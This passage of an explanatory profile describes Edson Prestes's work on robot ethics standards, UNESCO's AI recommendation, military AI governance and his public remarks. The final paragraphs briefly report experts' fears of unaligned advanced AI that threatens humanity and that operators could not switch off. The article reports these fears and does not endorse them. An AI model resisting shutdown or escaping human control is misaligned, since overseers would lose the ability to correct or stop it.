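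The note ends with five proposals. Prestes and his co-authors want new military ontologies, and they want debates on military AI to start from ontological standards. They also ask governments to bring standards organisations into the discussion, develop technical standards alongside regulation, and create one central, trusted source of information.

The note overlaps somewhat with the Commission's report, which recommends a central expert network that could maintain "trusted repositories". But no document shows that this idea came from the note, and the report cites the note for a more general point, that good recommendations require an understanding of how armed forces work. The Commission thanked three other experts by name for sustained work on the text.

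The report's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start and maintain it until the system is retired. Besides the expert network, the report makes four core recommendations to states. They should base military AI on international law and ethical principles, and make a legally binding agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They should also adopt national policies that keep people responsible for AI systems and require rigorous testing, and establish a permanent international dialogue. The five recommendations do not include a general ban on autonomous weapons.

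Prestes may have wanted a total ban. In a list of the experts published by HCSS (2024), the statement under his name is from a self-described pacifist who favours such a ban but considers it politically improbable, and has therefore chosen to work on safeguards. The same statement appears under two other experts' names, apparently through a copying error, so it is unclear whose it is.

GC REAIM closed in September 2025 with the publication of its report. Its members presented the report at the UN later that year, and commissioners and experts took part in the next summit on military AI, held in Spain in February 2026.

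### The World Economic Forum and smaller posts

Prestes was also a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on the Future of AI, a group of specialists from companies, universities and public bodies. The Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) lists him as a member for 2023–2024 and explains how to turn a value into something an auditor can check. In credit scoring, for instance, fairness becomes a rule against discrimination, then a requirement for diverse training data and bias audits, and finally regular checks of the results. This resembles the approach of IEEE 7007, but the paper is a joint work and doesn't attribute any part to him.

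His page lists many other affiliations, including a UNESCO working group on access to information and the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computing. He also describes himself as an adviser to the Carnegie Council's AI and equality initiative and a senior adviser to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. He gives no dates for these posts and doesn't say what he did in them.

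### Does advice that binds nobody matter?

The main criticism of such bodies is that governments and companies can praise their reports without changing what they do. None of the texts that Prestes worked on carries a penalty for ignoring it. There are also many such texts. In his foreword to the GC REAIM report, Yun quotes a UN advisory body's remark that there is "no shortage of documents and dialogues on AI governance".

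Defenders reply that governments will agree to more, and sooner, when a text isn't binding. The UNESCO negotiation offers some support for this. Russia and Iran wanted to tie a paragraph on open data to domestic legislation, which would have weakened it. Most other states refused, partly arguing that a non-binding text already left national law untouched. Governments also spent more than 40 hours debating amendments, which suggests they thought the wording mattered. Once a recommendation is adopted, officials can copy from it and campaigners can press governments to follow it.

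That reply is strongest where governments want to act and need help, as Chile did. It is much weaker for weapons, where a state that holds back may fear that its rivals won't. GC REAIM seems to have recognised this when it asked for a legally binding commitment on nuclear weapons. But it also suggested states could pursue the commitment through national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw.

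## What has he said in public about AI and robots?

Prestes has been hopeful about AI and robots, provided people look for the dangers early and governments make laws against those dangers. He set out this view in the summer of 2018, when the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asked technology experts whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030. Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* that 63% of the 979 respondents were hopeful and 37% thought most people would not be better off. The respondents weren't a scientific sample, so the figures can't be generalised to all experts.

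### The 2018 reply

In his short reply, Prestes says that every field, technological or not, has a good side and a bad side. To avoid the bad side, he wants people to promote a culture of "AI/Robotics for good", empathise with others, and ask whether a technology will be useful to others as well as themselves and whether it will cause harm. He also calls for national and international laws against harm to humans, "other living beings and the environment". He expects AI and robots to improve daily life in every field and make the environment more sustainable if developers put people and the ecosystem at the centre of their work.

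Prestes's most practical advice is that people should be "futurists" who anticipate harmful events, even improbable ones, and work out how to prevent them. This makes sense for widely used machines. Suppose a fault gives each robot a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone in a year of use. A hospital with one robot will probably never see such an injury, but a country with 10,000 of them should expect about ten a year.

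Another respondent, Mechthild Schmidt Feist of New York University, said that limiting misuse would take enforceable global legislation, which was "highly unlikely", and that nobody can easily predict every misuse. The second problem limits Prestes's method, because engineers can test for known hazards, such as a robot falling down stairs, but not for a misuse that nobody has invented yet. They can still keep a list of known harms and add new ones as they appear. P7007.1, the risk standard that Prestes's working group is drafting, could help with that.

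### Whose empathy?

Prestes discussed empathy again four years later, when EqualAI, a US non-profit, interviewed him for a podcast episode called "Can we ingrain empathy into our AI?" Metacast's *Dr. Edson Prestes* (2022) dates the episode to 14 September 2022. EqualAI's *Dr. Edson Prestes* lists topics including how to bring empathy into technology and his work on human rights for a digital world.

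The episode's title could refer to a machine that responds to people's feelings, or to one whose designers thought hard about the people it would affect. In 2018 Prestes was clearly talking about empathy in designers and other people. That meaning also fits better with IEEE 7007, which treats robots as unable to tell right from wrong. In the Pew canvass, Charles Ess, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, feared that people who hand empathy over to machines could lose it, as they lose other skills they no longer practise.

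Empathy is a sensible starting point for a designer, but it doesn't settle conflicts between users. A camera on a care robot may reassure a daughter and humiliate her elderly father. Even a designer who sympathises with both needs a rule, or a person with the authority to choose, to decide whose wishes come first.

### Fear of machines, and a warning to Brazil

The Brazilian technology site Canaltech interviewed Prestes in October 2017 for an article whose headline translates as "We don't need to be afraid of machines", according to Phi Robotics Research Lab's *Entrevista ao Canaltech* (2017).

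A year later he sounded much more worried about his own country. *In an interview to ONUBR, Prof. Edson Prestes gives his opinion* (Mantelli, 2018) gives the headline from the UN's Brazilian news service, in which an expert judges that Brazil "will be run over" by the digital revolution and automation. The editor put those words in quotation marks, so they are presumably Prestes's own. He had joined the UN's High-level Panel two months earlier.

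The two headlines are compatible, because a machine that physically threatens nobody can still ruin a Brazilian factory if a foreign competitor uses it first. But the headlines don't include the reasoning behind them, and "run over" could refer to jobs, companies or public services.

Experts in the Pew canvass disagreed about how automation would affect countries like Brazil. Ethem Alpaydın, a computer engineer at Bogazici University in Istanbul, expected AI to favour the developed countries that build it. Alpaydın argued that developing countries, with their mostly unskilled workers and low-tech exports, would face higher unemployment and lower incomes unless they used AI to add to their workers' skills. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thought automation would raise employment by lowering costs and so increasing demand for services. Both could be right, since the new jobs may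 not appear in the countries that lost the old ones. Brazil only partly fits Alpaydın's description. Its largest exports include soya, oil and iron ore, but it also builds passenger jets.

### Manipulation of users

The same UN news service later interviewed Prestes. Pittol (2019), in *Prof. Edson é entrevistado pela ONUBR*, reports the headline as saying that a Brazilian researcher was warning of the risk of users being manipulated in the digital world. The Phi Robotics Research Lab posted this notice on 16 October 2019, but the interview may be older, because the lab posted seven notices about Prestes that day, including one about the Pew canvass, which was already ten months old.

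Judith Donath, a Harvard fellow who writes about online social life, had described in the Pew canvass how such manipulation might work. Programs would draw on vast amounts of data about each person and imitate emotion well enough to seem like friends, but they would serve the sellers and politicians who controlled them. She expected the programs to become far better than humans at persuasion.

Consent is a weak protection here, because a user can agree to let a company hold personal data that the company then uses to manipulate them. IEEE 7007 can record the consent, but it can't create a duty to act in the user's interest. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, suggested such a duty in 2018. He hoped that companies' conversational AI would act as a fiduciary, as a lawyer must towards a client, and use what people disclose mainly for their benefit.

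### Regulation, and companies that ignore voluntary rules

The obvious objection to the standards and recommendations Prestes has worked on is that they are voluntary, so they restrain only the companies and states already willing to follow them. A careful company pays for audits and delays its products, while a competitor that does neither can sell sooner and at a lower price. Over time, the careful company may lose business.

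John Havens raised part of this problem in the Pew canvass. He was then executive director of the IEEE initiative that led to IEEE 7007, so he had good reason to believe in ethics standards, but he argued that human and environmental well-being suffers wherever companies put rapid growth and shareholders first. He wanted companies to measure success by their effects on people and the planet as well as by profit. A standard for robots can't make that change because it doesn't change the company's incentives.

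Prestes's 2018 reply partly answers this objection, because he asked for laws as well as a better culture. He kept to that position in the 2025 note on military AI, which treats standards as a complement to regulation, not a substitute.

That is a good answer for a country with a capable regulator, but it is less convincing internationally, because Prestes doesn't say how states would agree on a law or who would enforce it against a powerful state. Others in the canvass were more specific about enforcement. Meryl Alper of Northeastern University, for example, wanted officials with hands-on experience of AI to regulate the industry worldwide, and grassroots groups to audit the AI tools that governments use. Such audits could find violations that a government has little interest in looking for, as long as it gives the auditors access.

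### The gap in power

Prestes was optimistic about the Recommendation he had helped to draft when UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021. On his UFRGS page, he wrote of a "real chance to break the power asymmetry in the domain" and to create a better future that leaves no one behind.

He didn't specify whose power he meant. "Leave no one behind" is a UN slogan for the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals for 2030 covering poverty, health, the climate and other problems. He may therefore have been thinking of poorer countries, although the sentence could also refer to the gap between technology companies and the public. In 2019 he had already co-written an article with Alaa Khamis, Howard Li and Tamás Haidegger on how AI could serve the same goals.

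The gap will be hard to close, for reasons that Juan Ortiz Freuler of the World Wide Web Foundation set out in the Pew canvass. A data centre is expensive to build but cheap to run, so each extra piece of data costs less to store than the last. Whoever has more data can develop better AI, automate more work and undercut competitors. Freuler expected this cycle to concentrate power in a few companies. It would also tend to favour the countries where those companies are based.

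Poorer states had a say in the wording of UNESCO's Recommendation, and they can get help with their own AI policies. But the Recommendation doesn't provide them with data, computers or engineers, so Prestes's hope is more realistic for writing rules than for economic power. Andrea Romaoli Garcia, an international lawyer, went further in the canvass and argued that AI would be good for people only if richer countries helped poorer ones gain access to work and wealth.

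Grace Mutung'u of the Kenya ICT Action Network noted that governments in low- and middle-income countries were investing heavily in surveillance. Transferring AI technology to those governments could widen the gap in power between them and their citizens.

### Robot ethics and advanced AI

Prestes has continued to work on robot ethics as a guest editor of academic journals. He was a guest editor of a 2020 special issue of the *Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems* on the technology and ethics of robots that care for elderly people, and of a 2025 special issue of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*, "Robot Ethics – Fostering Acceptance, Trust, and Responsibility". Guest editors help choose the articles, but the views in them belong to their authors. The theme of the 2025 issue is well chosen, because acceptance and trust are good only when the robot is trustworthy. For example, a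 patient who trusts a care robot too much may not notice that it has brought the wrong medicine.

In December 2025 he spoke at a symposium in Vietnam called "AI Ethics and Safety for Humanity", according to *Designing AI for Humanity*, VinFuture's description of an interview with him. ELLIIT lists him as a participant in the 2026 focus period at Halmstad University in Sweden.

His main concerns seem to have changed little since 2018. He discussed empathy in 2018 and 2022, and asked for regulation in 2018 and 2025. His 2025 request was more technical, with far more attention to exact definitions, as one would expect after his years on IEEE 7007.

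Some respondents in the Pew canvass worried that people could lose control of advanced AI. Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risks, thought that human-level AI that wasn't aligned with human goals might appear before 2030. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, also expected general AI to threaten humanity's existence, but not until the second half of the century. Prestes didn't mention this danger in his reply, though his advice to prepare for improbable harms would cover it.

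The 2025 note's warning about drone swarms concerns a related but smaller problem. Operators who fail to predict what a swarm will do might still be able to switch it off, but they might not be able to switch off the kind of AI that Turchin and Dyer feared.
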